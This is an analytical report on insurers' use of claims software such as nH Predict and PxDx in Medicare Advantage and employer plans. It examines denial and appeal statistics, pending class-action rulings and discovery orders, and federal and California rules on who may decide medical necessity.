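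Among denials that patients appealed, 95 percent of those for nursing facilities were reversed, compared with 43 percent of those for rehabilitation hospitals. As a share of all denials, the gap is much smaller, 17 percent compared with 13, because patients refused a nursing facility appealed less often.

Narrowing the range would require knowing how the 885 unappealed denials compare with the 115 appealed ones. Patients and hospitals presumably appeal when they expect to win, which would make the unappealed denials more often correct. But people also fail to appeal because they are ill, alone or unaware that they can. If 10 percent of the unappealed denials were wrong, the overall share of wrong denials would be about 18 percent, and if half were wrong it would be about 54 percent. The best direct evidence comes from HHS OIG, which reviewed denied requests from June 2019 and reported in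 2022 that 13 percent had met Medicare's coverage rules.

Even 9.3 percent is not a firm minimum, because a reversal doesn't always mean that the original denial was wrong.

- **New documents.** Insurers blame many denials on incomplete paperwork. Suppose a hospital forgets to mention a patient's infected wound and adds it on appeal. The policy covered her care all along, so the denial was wrongful, although the reviewer could not have known. If the wound became infected only after the denial, the reviewer was right the first time and the insurer was also right to reverse. Nursing facility appeals took six days on average, long enough for a hospital patient's condition to change.
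- **Partial reversals.** KFF counts an appeal as successful if the insurer gives way on any part of it. An insurer that refused 14 therapy sessions and then approved two counts the same as one that approved all 14.
- **Concessions.** KFF points out that a plan that expects few appeals may prefer to reverse a denial rather than risk its star ratings before the independent reviewer.

If one reversal in three happened for such reasons, the minimum would fall to 6.2 percent. The maximum is also uncertain, because it assumes that insurers were right every time they upheld their own denials. Without that assumption, the maximum would rise to 100 percent.

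UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 percent of the denials that patients appealed, so its appeals process in effect no longer separated good denials from bad ones. Either almost all of those denials were wrong or the company did little to contest the appeals. In both cases, a patient who appealed was nearly certain to get nursing facility care, while a patient with the same needs who did not appeal went without it unless someone filed a new request. Their evidence of coverage does not make this care depend on whether a patient appeals.

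Insurers could also lower their reversal rate without making fewer mistakes. In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to identify denials likely to lead to an appeal, according to documents obtained by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The stated aim was to make the correct decision early, which would help patients if the company did so for everyone. If it took extra care only with people likely to appeal, successful appeals would fall while wrongful denials of everybody else continued. The documents describe plans for such a tool but don't describe it being used.

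### The "90 percent error rate"

A reversal rate among appeals is not an error rate, for software or for people, because it covers only the denials that were appealed. Patients suing UnitedHealth alleged in 2023 that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate. They based that figure on appeals, more than 90 percent of which ended in reversal. The inspector general's 97 percent reversal rate for naviHealth seems to support them, but it also counts only appealed denials.

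Suppose a tool reviews 1,000 patients and recommends denying 100, and a doctor signs every denial. Half of those denials are wrong. Ten patients appeal, and the nine who were wrongly denied win. The reversal rate is 90 percent, but 50 percent of all denials were wrong, and the tool was wrong about 5 percent of all patients, assuming its approvals were correct.

naviHealth's real figures allow a similar calculation for nursing facility admissions. It denied 14 percent of requests. If patients appealed 18 percent of its denials, the average for all insurers, then reversed denials made up about 2.4 percent of the requests it handled. If every unappealed denial was also wrong, the figure would be about 13.9 percent. The true share of patients whom naviHealth wrongly refused admission therefore lies somewhere between about 2 and 14 percent, subject to the same doubts about what a reversal proves.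 That could still mean thousands of people a month, and it is nowhere near 90 percent.

These denials also concern admission, while nH Predict estimates the length of a stay. Its errors are therefore measured in days. In the earlier example, the median of 17 days was wrong for all ten patients, since none needed exactly 17, but using it as a cutoff wrongly denied five. Reversals of admission denials don't measure either kind of error.

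Reviewers probably weren't using nH Predict for admissions when they issued the June 2024 denials, since UnitedHealth and its critics agree that this practice had ended by the summer of 2023. LeadingAge nonetheless attributes naviHealth's reversals to its "algorithm or AI tools." Optum has said that naviHealth is not used to make adverse coverage decisions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. That is hard to reconcile with the inspector general's count of naviHealth's denials, unless Optum meant only the software.

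The lawsuit is mainly about coverage that ended during a stay, and neither the KFF figures nor the inspector general's studies measure how often insurers wrongly end such coverage. LeadingAge says that nursing facilities must file two to four more requests per patient, on average, after the first approval. Patients appeal the end of coverage to Medicare's outside contractor, so the outcomes of those appeals would be a better test of the plaintiffs' claim than the insurers' reversals of their own admission denials.

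### Did software cause UnitedHealth's increase?

The strongest statistical case against UnitedHealth's automation comes from the Senate investigation. UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7 percent of requests for post-acute care in 2019, 10.9 percent in 2020, 16.3 percent in 2021 and 22.7 percent in 2022. Over the same four years its denial rate for all kinds of care rose only from 7.3 to 7.6 percent, so the increase in post-acute denials was not visible in the figures it reported to CMS.

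The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations also obtained the figures by type of facility, for UnitedHealthcare and its two largest competitors:

| Share of requests denied | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare, nursing facilities | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| UnitedHealthcare, rehabilitation hospitals | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| UnitedHealthcare, long-term hospitals | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
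| Humana, nursing facilities | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| Humana, rehabilitation hospitals | 55.4% | 42.3% | 49.5% | 51.3% |
| CVS, nursing facilities | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |
| CVS, rehabilitation hospitals | 39.3% | 37.9% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

The timing fits the suspicion that software was responsible for the rise in denials. In early 2021, less than a year after buying naviHealth, UnitedHealth tested the approval model that increased denials. In March, an internal committee announced it was moving post-acute care for Medicare Advantage members to naviHealth. Denial rates were highest in 2022, the first full year under that arrangement.

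Applying the 2019 denial rates to the 2022 requests gives an overall rate of 8.7 percent, the same as in 2019, so a shift toward facilities with higher denial rates does not explain the rise. The Senate staff also found no sign that members had become healthier, which might have explained more denials. Insurers temporarily relaxed their rules because of the pandemic, which could exaggerate the rise from 2020, but the rate was even lower in 2019, before the pandemic.

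UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for nursing facilities was only 1.4 percent in 2019, compared with 7.1 percent at Humana and 18.8 percent at CVS. If the company had been approving almost anything, part of the later increase may have been a correction of wrongful payments. Its rate had also tripled by 2020, before the 2021 move to naviHealth, although its plans had bought some services from naviHealth since July 2019.

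Requests to UnitedHealthcare for home health services more than quadrupled in 2022. The company told Senate staff that the increase had nothing to do with nursing facility denials, and attributed it to new approval requirements, a change in Medicare's billing period from 60 days to 30, and patients who had come to prefer care at home. The staff noted that home health use in traditional Medicare fell by 1.3 percent that year, which counts against the last explanation but not the others.

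nH Predict is an especially poor explanation for the denials at hospitals. UnitedHealthcare issued about 52,000 more post-acute denials in 2022 than in 2019. Nursing facilities account for about 31,000 of them, rehabilitation hospitals for 18,000 and long-term hospitals for 3,000. UnitedHealth says it did not use the tool for either kind of hospital. The company also told the Senate staff that the tool did not decide nursing facility admissions, and that the 2022 presentation was in error if it suggested otherwise. The plaintiffs dispute how narrowly the company used nH Predict, but even on their account it was one of several things that changed at once.

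Humana had used naviHealth since 2017, and its nursing facility denials did not rise in the Senate figures. That would make it a useful comparison, but the figures may leave out requests that contractors decided, which are the ones that matter here. The Senate table gives Humana about 66,000 nursing facility requests for all of 2022, while the inspector general counted 26,450 in June 2024 alone.

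UnitedHealth's denial rate for nursing facility requests did not fall after reviewers stopped running reports from the nH Predict software with the cases they referred to physicians. The rate was 12.6 percent in 2022, before the change, and 12.9 percent in June 2024, about a year after it. In a July 2026 letter, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations presented this as an increase that would mean thousands more denials a year, but at the June volume, 0.3 percentage points comes to about 1,500.

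This is weak evidence that the reports were not needed to keep denials at that level. One month may not represent a year, and the company's monthly requests had nearly doubled, which suggests that the two sources counted different things. Reviewers might also have kept habits they learned from the software, or the company might have replaced it with something else.

Differences in denial rates may reflect financial incentives as well as software. For-profit plans denied 13 percent of nursing facility requests in June 2024 and nonprofit plans denied 8 percent, according to LeadingAge. The inspector general concluded that money "may be partially driving" the difference, although the two groups may also serve different regions and hire different contractors. Denial rates were highest for the most expensive facilities, which could be because companies were trying to save money or because the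 criteria for those facilities are the hardest to meet.

CVS's internal documents are more direct evidence of motive. The company calculated that denying requests for stays in hospitals and other facilities had saved more than $660 million in 2018. In March 2022 it set aside a plan to require fewer approvals because the lost savings were "too large to move forward." Its denial rate for post-acute care rose only from about 24 to 26 percent between 2019 and 2022. But its denials rose by about 70 percent, from 36,000 to 61,000, because it made 57.5 percent more post-acute requests subject to approval while its membership grew by roughly 40 percent. CVS could deny more care by reviewing more requests, which software makes cheaper, without stricter reviewers or a faulty algorithm.

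### What waiting does to patients

In 2025, the median response to a standard request took about a day in all three markets that KFF studied. The people who face long waits are those whose insurer refuses at first.

In June 2024, a denial delayed post-acute care by five to six days on average. LeadingAge reports that 17 percent of nursing facility appeals took ten days or more. If the 2,313 patients who won their appeals waited six days each, their delays that month totaled nearly 14,000 days, many of them spent in the hospital. Many Medicare Advantage members pay a daily charge for hospital stays, so some also paid for the extra days.

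Such waits plausibly harm patients, but the medical evidence is less exact. A longer hospital stay raises a patient's risk of infection, and studies suggest that starting rehabilitation late can leave people needing more care, as Healthcare Dive reports. The senators' letter quotes a January 2026 systematic review by Jacob Murphy and colleagues, which found that prior authorization delays were "associated with measurable patient harm." Such an association can arise even if the delays don't cause the harm, because insurers scrutinize expensive care for very sick people, who do worse anyway.

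The Senate report, though hostile to the insurers, acknowledges studies in which Medicare Advantage members used less post-acute care than people in traditional Medicare and did as well or better. One, by Amit Kumar and colleagues in 2018, followed patients with hip fractures. These studies mostly rely on data from 2018 or earlier, before UnitedHealthcare's denials rose, and people who choose private plans may differ from those who do not. Still, the studies are a reason not to assume that every lost day in a nursing facility made someone sicker.

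About 11,000 people whose insurers refused to cover a nursing facility stay in June 2024 never appealed. Some went home and recovered. Others may have paid for a stay themselves, had a later request approved or returned to the hospital, but the HHS inspector general's counts don't separate these groups. Insurers could learn how refusals affect patients by tracking similar patients whose requests happened to reach strict or lenient reviewers and comparing what happened to them. The inspector general plans to review the medical records of a sample of post-acute cases, which should show whether those patients qualified for the care but not necessarily what happened to them afterward.

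## What courts have allowed policyholders to prove

A lawsuit can force an insurer to hand over records that might settle whether software led it to refuse care it owed, which published statistics cannot do. Few policyholders reach that stage. American law gives them no general right to have a person decide their claims, so a patient cannot sue simply because software made the decision. She must identify a promise or a law that the insurer broke, and a loss that followed.

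Federal law removes many of the grounds on which a policyholder might otherwise sue. The Medicare Act overrides most state law for members of Medicare Advantage plans, and ERISA overrides much of it for members of employer plans. The surviving lawsuits mostly concern whether the insurer followed its own statement about who would decide claims, not whether it decided them correctly.

Most of the law so far comes from three proposed class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of many. *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, in Minnesota, and *Barrows v. Humana*, in Kentucky, concern nH Predict, which estimates the length of nursing facility stays. *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, in California, concerns PxDx, which compares billing codes.

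None of the three cases has gone to trial, and no judge or jury in them has found that software caused a wrongful denial. The main rulings came on motions to dismiss, where the only question is whether the law would offer a remedy if the allegations were true. Judges have considered evidence on only two narrow points, and they sided with the insurers on both. One found that the claims of three of the Cigna patients had never gone through PxDx. Another, deciding which documents the parties should exchange, accepted for that purpose that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for rehabilitation or long-term hospitals. The patients' lawyers had offered no contrary evidence on either point.

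### The appeals a Medicare patient must finish first

A patient who disputes a Medicare coverage decision normally has to go through four levels of appeal before a court will hear her case. She appeals to an outside review organization, asks it to reconsider, goes before an administrative law judge, and applies to the Medicare Appeals Council. None of the nine plaintiffs in *Lokken* had completed all four levels.

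The plaintiffs argued that they did not have to finish their appeals because they were challenging how UnitedHealth made decisions, not the denials themselves. Judge John Tunheim of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota disagreed in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) because the complaint arose from the denials, but he excused the plaintiffs from the requirement.

The first was harm that later payment could not repair. Patients who lose coverage mid-stay must pay for the care themselves or go without, and the complaint describes some who went without and became sicker or died. Tunheim also accepted, for purposes of the motion, that finishing the appeals process was close to impossible. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and that it paid the few claims that neared the last stage.

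If that allegation is true, some reversals that seem to show that the appeals system works also kept the denials out of court. But an insurer may pay a late-stage claim because it decided it was wrong, or because paying costs less than the hearing, and the plaintiffs' explanation has not yet been tested against evidence.

### Why the contract claims survived

The patients brought seven claims under state law. Under the Medicare Act, federal standards for Medicare Advantage plans override any state law or regulation except those on licensing and solvency. Until Congress changed the act in 2003, the standards overrode only state laws that were inconsistent with them. Tunheim applied a test from the federal appeals court for his region, under which a state claim fails if it regulates the same subject as a federal Medicare standard or frustrates that standard's purpose.

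Five claims failed, including one for insurance bad faith, which often allows policyholders to recover more than the unpaid benefit. Tunheim reasoned that a court deciding that claim would have to judge whether the denial, and the use of nH Predict to make it, were reasonable. Federal rules already govern how these plans make coverage decisions. Tunheim rejected the other claims for the same reason. They were brought under Oregon, Minnesota and California statutes on unfair insurance or business practices, and for money UnitedHealth allegedly owed for care and unjustly kept.

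The other two claims survived because UnitedHealth's plan documents state that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about members' care, based on whether the care is appropriate and covered. A court can compare that statement with what the company did without deciding what Medicare covers. The patients may therefore argue that UnitedHealth breached its contract and the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a duty in ordinary contract law not to deprive the other side of what it bargained for.

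The law firm DLA Piper (2025) described this as separating the denial from the allegation that the insurer's use of AI breached its contract. The separation can produce odd results. Suppose a UnitedHealth physician spends 40 minutes on a patient's records, misreads them and ends her coverage two weeks early. Another physician ends a patient's coverage on the date the software gave, without opening the file, but that patient has recovered. Under the surviving theory, only the second patient has a claim, although only the first lost care that her plan owed her.

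It also leaves the patients dependent on UnitedHealth's wording. The company could weaken future claims by deleting the sentence, if Medicare's rules for these documents allow that. And the sentence does not bar staff from using software. UnitedHealth's lawyers "strongly deny" that AI replaces clinicians' individual decisions, so the patients will have to prove that clinicians only appeared to decide (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Motions Hearing*, 2024).

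### What UnitedHealth must hand over

UnitedHealth asked Tunheim to reconsider. He refused, but confirmed that the patients could sue only over breaches of terms in the evidence of coverage. The company then proposed to split discovery, the stage at which each side must give the other its relevant records. The first part would cover only whether the company had used nH Predict in place of physicians for the patients named in the suit, and the company would then seek judgment in its favor.

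Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins, who manages discovery in the case, rejected that plan because the evidence about the named patients was too entangled with the evidence about everyone else. In March 2026 Elkins ruled on seven categories of records. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) divides them roughly as follows:

| Category | Ordered | Refused or limited |
|---|---|---|
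| Policies on post-acute claims | Nursing facility policies and staff training since January 2017; documents analyzing or discussing nH Predict | Records on rehabilitation and long-term hospitals; documents on compliance with accepted medical standards |
| Development of nH Predict | How it works, its design goals and expected benefits, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, and who they were | Source code, data, rules and the medical guidelines underneath |
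| Purchase of naviHealth | Documents on buying it to handle post-acute claims; projected savings on those claims | The companies' overall value, revenue and profits |
| Investigations | Records of government inquiries into AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Staff incentives | Evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
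| Oversight of AI | The AI review board's records on nH Predict and the names of its members | Nothing |
| Notices ending coverage | Names and phone numbers of staff involved, beyond those who handled the named patients' cases | Elkins took into account that the staff number in the thousands |

The patients can now look for evidence of the pressure that former coordinators described. Performance reviews that penalized coordinators for stays longer than the estimate would support the claim that clinicians did not really decide. The savings projections are more ambiguous, because an insurer may expect to save money by no longer paying for days that patients do not need. A projection would help the patients mainly if it assumed shorter stays regardless of patients' condition.

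The court in Elkins held that the source code, data and rules were not relevant to the contract claims, which depend on who made the decisions, not on whether the software's estimates were fair.

The order also cites the Senate finding that UnitedHealth's rate of post-acute denials more than doubled after it began using naviHealth. Elkins used this finding to explain why records from before July 2019 were relevant, since the company's conduct before and after the change could be circumstantial evidence of a breach. The ruling covers which records the patients may see, and Elkins did not find that nH Predict caused the rise.

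### What a broken promise is worth

To win a contract claim, the patients must prove loss, and they propose two ways to measure it. One is compensation for the harm the breaches caused each person. The other is a "price premium," the extra amount members paid because they believed clinicians would decide their claims.

Suppose a member pays $30 a month, and an economist estimates that buyers would have paid 10 percent less if they had known that software would decide their claims. By this measure, she overpaid by $36 a year, and a million members like her overpaid by $36 million. The patient who wrongly lost 17 days in a nursing facility at $500 a day lost $8,500, but she too would receive $36 for the year. Many Medicare Advantage plans charge no premium of their own, so it is unclear what their members would have overpaid.

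In 2026 UnitedHealth set out to block the price-premium claim with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally bars customers from suing over a rate that a regulator has approved. Medicare Advantage insurers submit bids to CMS each year, and their premiums result from that process. The company would argue that a court cannot decide that members should have paid less than the approved price.

The immediate dispute was about timing, because UnitedHealth Group filed *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) on August 10, more than a year after the deadline for changing its answer to the complaint. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the patients say they described the overpayment theory in their first complaint in 2023 and used the words "price premium" in a July 2024 disclosure. By their account, UnitedHealth argued that it had not understood the theory well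 enough to raise the defense earlier. The company told them in May 2026 that it would raise the defense, then waited almost three months to file. During that time, they say, it tried to make their consent a condition of producing its bids to CMS.

The patients' stronger argument concerns what CMS knew. They cite an earlier Minnesota ruling against Illinois Farmers, an auto insurer, that the doctrine did not apply to a practice the company had not disclosed to the regulator. If UnitedHealth's bids never explained how it would use nH Predict, the patients can argue that CMS did not approve a price for coverage of that kind. UnitedHealth can reply that CMS approves the premium, whatever the company tells it about claim reviews.

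UnitedHealth Group filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) on September 4, which suggests it got at least some of the changes it wanted. Permission to raise a defense would not make it valid, and no ruling on its validity was known in early December.

The next major step is class certification, the judge's decision on whether the named patients may represent everyone else. Elkins (2026), *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gives the patients until December 31, 2026, to ask for it. UnitedHealth must respond by March 4, 2027, and the patients may reply by April 5. The case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027, more than four years after it began. Estates have already replaced three people who were suing in their own names in February 2025.

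### Humana's members and the lesser product

The judge in *Barrows* reached a similar result through somewhat different reasoning in August 2025. Humana's members claim that they paid for individual assessment by medical professionals and got a computer's estimate instead. According to the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025), members have to finish Medicare's appeals if they seek money because a particular denial was wrong, but not if they seek money because they received a lesser product.

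The judge then excused the members from finishing their appeals anyway, for much the same reasons as Tunheim. According to the complaint, Sharon Merkley kept winning her appeals, yet Humana refused to cover the same care seven times in a month and issued five more denials after a later hospital stay. Tunheim had treated every claim in *Lokken* as a dispute about benefits, so the two judges disagree about whether plaintiffs who object only to the process must appeal before suing. That could matter to future plaintiffs who lack allegations like Merkley's.

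The two rulings also differ on which claims federal law displaces:

| Claim | *Lokken* | *Barrows* |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Proceeds | Proceeds |
| Implied covenant of good faith | Proceeds | Proceeds |
| Unjust enrichment | Preempted | Proceeds |
| Fraud | Not brought | Proceeds |
| Insurance bad faith | Preempted | Preempted, as the members conceded |
| State unfair-practice laws | Preempted | Preempted |

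The split over unjust enrichment comes from how the lawyers framed it. UnitedHealth's patients said the company had kept money it owed for their care, and a court cannot decide that without deciding what Medicare covers. Humana's members said the company had kept premiums for a service it did not deliver. (One sentence of the Kentucky opinion lists this claim as preempted, but the judge's reasoning and final order let it proceed.)

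Humana argued that the evidence of coverage was not a contract. The judge pointed out that the document is described in its own text as "part of our contract with you." But its promises may be harder to enforce than UnitedHealth's sentence about clinicians. Humana's *Defendant's Post-Argument Supplemental Brief in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) quotes one of the promises at issue, to "work with" members' doctors to help them get the most appropriate care for members. A company could rely heavily on software and still plausibly claim to have done that.

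Humana also argued that CMS already polices misleading plan documents. The judge responded that, by the members' account, CMS would never review Humana's conduct because no member would ever finish the appeals process. Humana maintains that federal law bars the whole case and has preserved that argument for appeal.

In July 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states held that customers cannot use state law to challenge how UnitedHealthcare markets its Medicare Advantage plans, as Hilton (2026) reported in *Appeals court tosses lawsuit accusing UnitedHealth of misleading seniors*. Courts in Kentucky and Minnesota do not have to follow that ruling, but it may help Humana against the fraud claim, which similarly concerns what the company failed to tell people before they bought a plan. The ruling is less relevant to the contract claims, which rest on the promises in the documents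 rather than on how the company sold the plans.

Both sides in *Barrows* expected to finish discovery on schedule, according to the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Scheduling Order* (2026), which records a February conference.

### ERISA's remedies and Cigna's medical directors

Members of private employer plans are covered by a different federal law, ERISA, which gives them two main ways to sue over a denied claim. They can ask for the benefit the plan owes them, or for "appropriate equitable relief" when someone running the plan breaks its terms or the statute. Equitable relief usually means a court order to do or stop doing something. It sometimes includes money, but not ordinary damages for pain, lost wages or a worsened illness. A member who wins a dispute over a $350 blood test can recover the $350, interest and perhaps her lawyer's fees.

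In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California applied these rules to PxDx in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Six patients had sued. Three of them, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, could not challenge PxDx because Cigna had not used it on their claims. Julie Kessel, a Cigna physician, swore that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter listing the services, diagnosis codes and coverage policy, and Cigna had no such letters for these patients. Their lawyers alleged that Cigna often conceals its use of PxDx but produced no evidence.

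To sue in federal court, a person needs standing, which means an injury that the challenged conduct caused and that a court could remedy. A wrongful denial is an injury, so all six patients could sue for their benefits. But a patient can sue over PxDx only if it caused her denial.

The claim for benefits then failed for everyone. Kisting-Leung had quoted a Cigna coverage policy under which her ultrasound appeared to be medically necessary. Drozd held that the coverage policy, which Cigna's software applies, is a guideline and not the plan, and that a member has to identify the plan terms that entitle her to payment. Her lawyers quoted only one passage from the plans, a promise to pay for covered and medically necessary care, which he found too general. He let the lawyers try again, but they went ahead with the remaining claims, and Cigna answered the existing complaint that May.

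The patients had more success with their claim that Cigna had violated its fiduciary duty under ERISA, which required it to act for the plans' members and follow the plans' terms. The plans state that a medical director decides medical necessity. Cigna argued that it had followed this term because medical directors sign the denials.

Courts defer to a company's reasonable reading of a plan only if the plan gives the company discretion to interpret its terms. Otherwise, they decide the meaning themselves. Judge Drozd assumed that Cigna was entitled to deference but still ruled against it because its reading conflicted with the plan's plain language. He held that if a plan requires a medical director to decide, it does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button."

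Under the ruling, Cigna broke the plan's terms if its medical directors did nothing but push the button. Cigna says they review each claim, and Drozd did not decide whether that is true. The test could apply well beyond PxDx, because many insurers promise that a clinician will make or approve each denial. But Drozd's reading does not bind other judges, and the case would be much harder if a physician had spent two minutes on a claim with help from the software.

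ERISA's remedies fit this kind of breach awkwardly. The obvious remedy for a decision that no physician made is to have a physician make it, which lawyers call reprocessing. The regional appeals court held in *Wit v. United Behavioral Health* (2023) that members can get reprocessing if the company applied the wrong standard and they might qualify under the right one, but not as equitable relief over guidelines unrelated to their own claims for benefits. The Cigna patients want an order changing how Cigna handles claims and repayment of money they say it wrongly gained, rather than reprocessing.

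### California's rule about physicians

The patients also sued under California's unfair competition law, which lets people sue over conduct that breaks another statute. Here, that statute allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny a request on grounds of medical necessity. Drozd took as true the allegation that doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, and concluded that they could not even have overseen the software.

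ERISA overrides state laws that relate to employer plans, and Drozd agreed that a suit over how Cigna processed claims relates to those plans. But ERISA does not override state laws that regulate insurance. He held that the physician rule regulates insurance because it changes what insurers may sell. Californians can no longer buy a cheaper policy that lets someone or something other than a health professional decide medical necessity.

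That exception does not extend to self-funded plans, which cover about seven in ten workers with employer coverage. In *FMC Corp. v. Holliday* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that states cannot use their insurance laws to regulate these plans. Even if Drozd's reasoning prevails, a state law that requires a physician to decide may therefore protect one Cigna member but not another, although the same software screened both claims.

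By August 2026 only two of the six patients remained, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch. Rentsch had filed his benefits and California-law claims too late, partly because his complaint mentions a 2016 denial letter that referred to PxDx. Cigna has since denied sending him that letter. His fiduciary claim survived because ERISA sets a later deadline for people who did not actually know of the breach, and he says he learned of PxDx from ProPublica in 2023. Dababneh therefore appears to be the only remaining patient with a claim under California law.

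Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties are sharing documents and witnesses with *Snyder v. Cigna*, a second class action over PxDx, in Connecticut. They proposed that the California patients seek class certification by October 29, 2026, and that Cigna respond by January 11, 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for November 30, 2027.

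### Who can still sue for bad faith

People can still sue under state bad-faith law if neither the Medicare Act nor ERISA covers them. They include homeowners, people who buy their own health insurance and many government employees, whose plans ERISA exempts. They can use an insurer's reliance on software as evidence of bad faith even if that reliance is not itself wrongful. For example, proof that nobody opened the file helps to show that the insurer had no reasonable basis for the denial or did not properly investigate.

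What an insurer may owe for using claims software carelessly depends more on the type of policy than on how careless it was. Suppose the software rejects a $20,000 roof claim because it counted seven hail hits, and the adjuster signs the letter without looking at the photographs, which plainly show twelve. A Texas homeowner can argue that the insurer failed to investigate, and may recover more than the $20,000. A member of a private employer plan whose surgery claim is denied the same way can generally recover only the benefit. A Medicare Advantage member has to take the denial through the Medicare appeals process.

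Policyholders can also sue under federal laws that do not depend on the wording of the policy, as the homeowners in *Huskey v. State Farm* are doing under the Fair Housing Act.

### Why a class is hard to certify

Few people would hire a lawyer over $36 in premiums or a $350 test, so the three cases matter mostly as class actions. To certify a class that seeks money, a federal judge generally has to find that the members' shared questions outweigh their individual ones. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the answer to a common question must help resolve every member's claim at once.

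Whether a plan owed someone more nursing care is not such a question. Of the ten patients in the earlier example, five lost days they needed and five did not. Telling them apart required looking at each person's condition on the day coverage ended. A court would have to do that for thousands of people, many of whom have died.

Asking who made the decisions avoids some of this work. Every member had the same promise, and if naviHealth told all its physicians to follow the estimate, one set of documents could prove the breach for everyone. But the evidence may vary by patient. Suppose that among 1,000 patients whose coverage ended, physicians wrote their own reasons in 600 cases and copied the software's date in 400. Someone would then have to read the files to learn in which cases a clinician made the decision.

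The price premium theory does not depend on the files, because it treats everyone who bought a plan as having overpaid. Humana's members seek to represent all buyers of its Medicare Advantage plans, including those who never filed a claim. They would instead have to prove a uniform loss. An expert would have to estimate what people would have paid for a plan that used software this way, although no insurer openly sold one. In the *Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), Humana argues that individual questions will outweigh common ones, and that the members "cannot possibly propose" a way to calculate damages for the whole class.

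The Cigna patients may have the easiest case to certify, since PxDx applied the same steps to every claim and the patients want a court order changing the process. Judges can certify a class seeking such an order without finding that common questions outweigh individual ones, provided the company treated the whole group the same way. But Cigna says Dababneh and Rentsch left its plans years ago, and the judge in *Huskey* refused to consider changing State Farm's practices at the request of someone who was no longer a customer.

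## Rules on automated decisions and how they are enforced

Regulators can examine an insurer's files without a certified class or a patient's lawsuit. Federal and state regulators have also begun to write rules for claims software, most of which allow insurers to use it. Some rules require the insurer to judge each patient individually or to have a qualified person make the denial. Others require it to publish figures or to supervise its own systems. Because these requirements differ, an insurer can meet one and still violate another.

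### Judging each patient individually

New federal rules for Medicare Advantage took effect on January 1, 2024. The current text of eCFR's *Benefits and Beneficiary Protections* requires insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the patient's own medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. Insurers must also follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria, and may add their own only where Medicare's are not fully established.

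CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024), a memo to insurers, applies these rules to software. An insurer may use an algorithm to predict the length of a stay, but "that prediction alone cannot be used as the basis to terminate" care. Coverage can end only if the patient no longer qualifies for the care, and the insurer must reassess the patient before it issues the termination notice.

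The other two conditions mostly prevent an insurer from getting around the word "alone" by combining the prediction with a glance at the chart. The 83-year-old woman with the broken hip, for example, had a wound that became infected on day 13. To end her coverage on day 17, the insurer must give notice by day 15, because Medicare patients get at least two days' warning. A reviewer who relied on records from day 10 would break the rule by not reassessing her. Ending her coverage after reading the notes from day 14 would also break it, because she still needed daily skilled care.

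An auditor could compare the date of the newest clinical record in the insurer's file with the date of the notice ending a patient's coverage, then read the record to see whether she still qualified. If she appeals, the insurer has to prove that ending her coverage was correct.

CMS also requires insurers to post their own coverage criteria on a free public website. Because posted criteria are static, CMS wrote that AI "cannot be used to shift the coverage criteria over time." Suppose a model learns that patients at one nursing home tend to stay longer and begins recommending earlier end dates there. The nursing home's history is not a Medicare criterion, so an insurer that followed the model would be applying an unpublished rule that no employee had written. An auditor would need the model's inputs to detect that rule.

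Under the memo, if a patient's doctor orders a particular type of facility and the patient meets Medicare's criteria for it, the insurer also may not refuse and send the patient somewhere else. It may offer a cheaper alternative, which the patient may decline.

To check insurers' added criteria, CMS has drafted a form that requires insurers to list each one beside the exact Medicare wording it interprets. In CMS's example, a Medicare rule covers a service for people with "severe chronic pain." An insurer that read "severe" as at least seven on a ten-point scale would have to list that cutoff, so readers of the form could see how the insurer had narrowed the wording. According to CMS's *Response to comments (60-day)*, insurers asked for a narrower definition of "internal coverage criteria," which could leave some cutoffs off the form.

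### Who may deny a claim

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect on January 1, 2025. *AI in Medicine* (2024), from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, describes it as requiring a licensed professional to make an individualized decision for each member. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), bars software from basing its determination "solely on a group dataset." It also bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues" may do that, after considering the doctor's recommendation and the patient's history.

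The state ban on relying solely on group data closely fits nH Predict, but the Medicare Act overrides most state law for Medicare Advantage members, so they have to use the similar federal rule.

If Cigna's medical directors see only the codes and basic information on the bill when they use PxDx, Cigna would find it difficult to meet the duty to consider the patient's history. A computer log showing that the physician signed the denial without opening any medical record would be evidence of a breach. But the act covers decisions about medical necessity. An insurer that rejected the same bill as incomplete and asked the clinic for the right diagnosis could argue that it had made no such decision.

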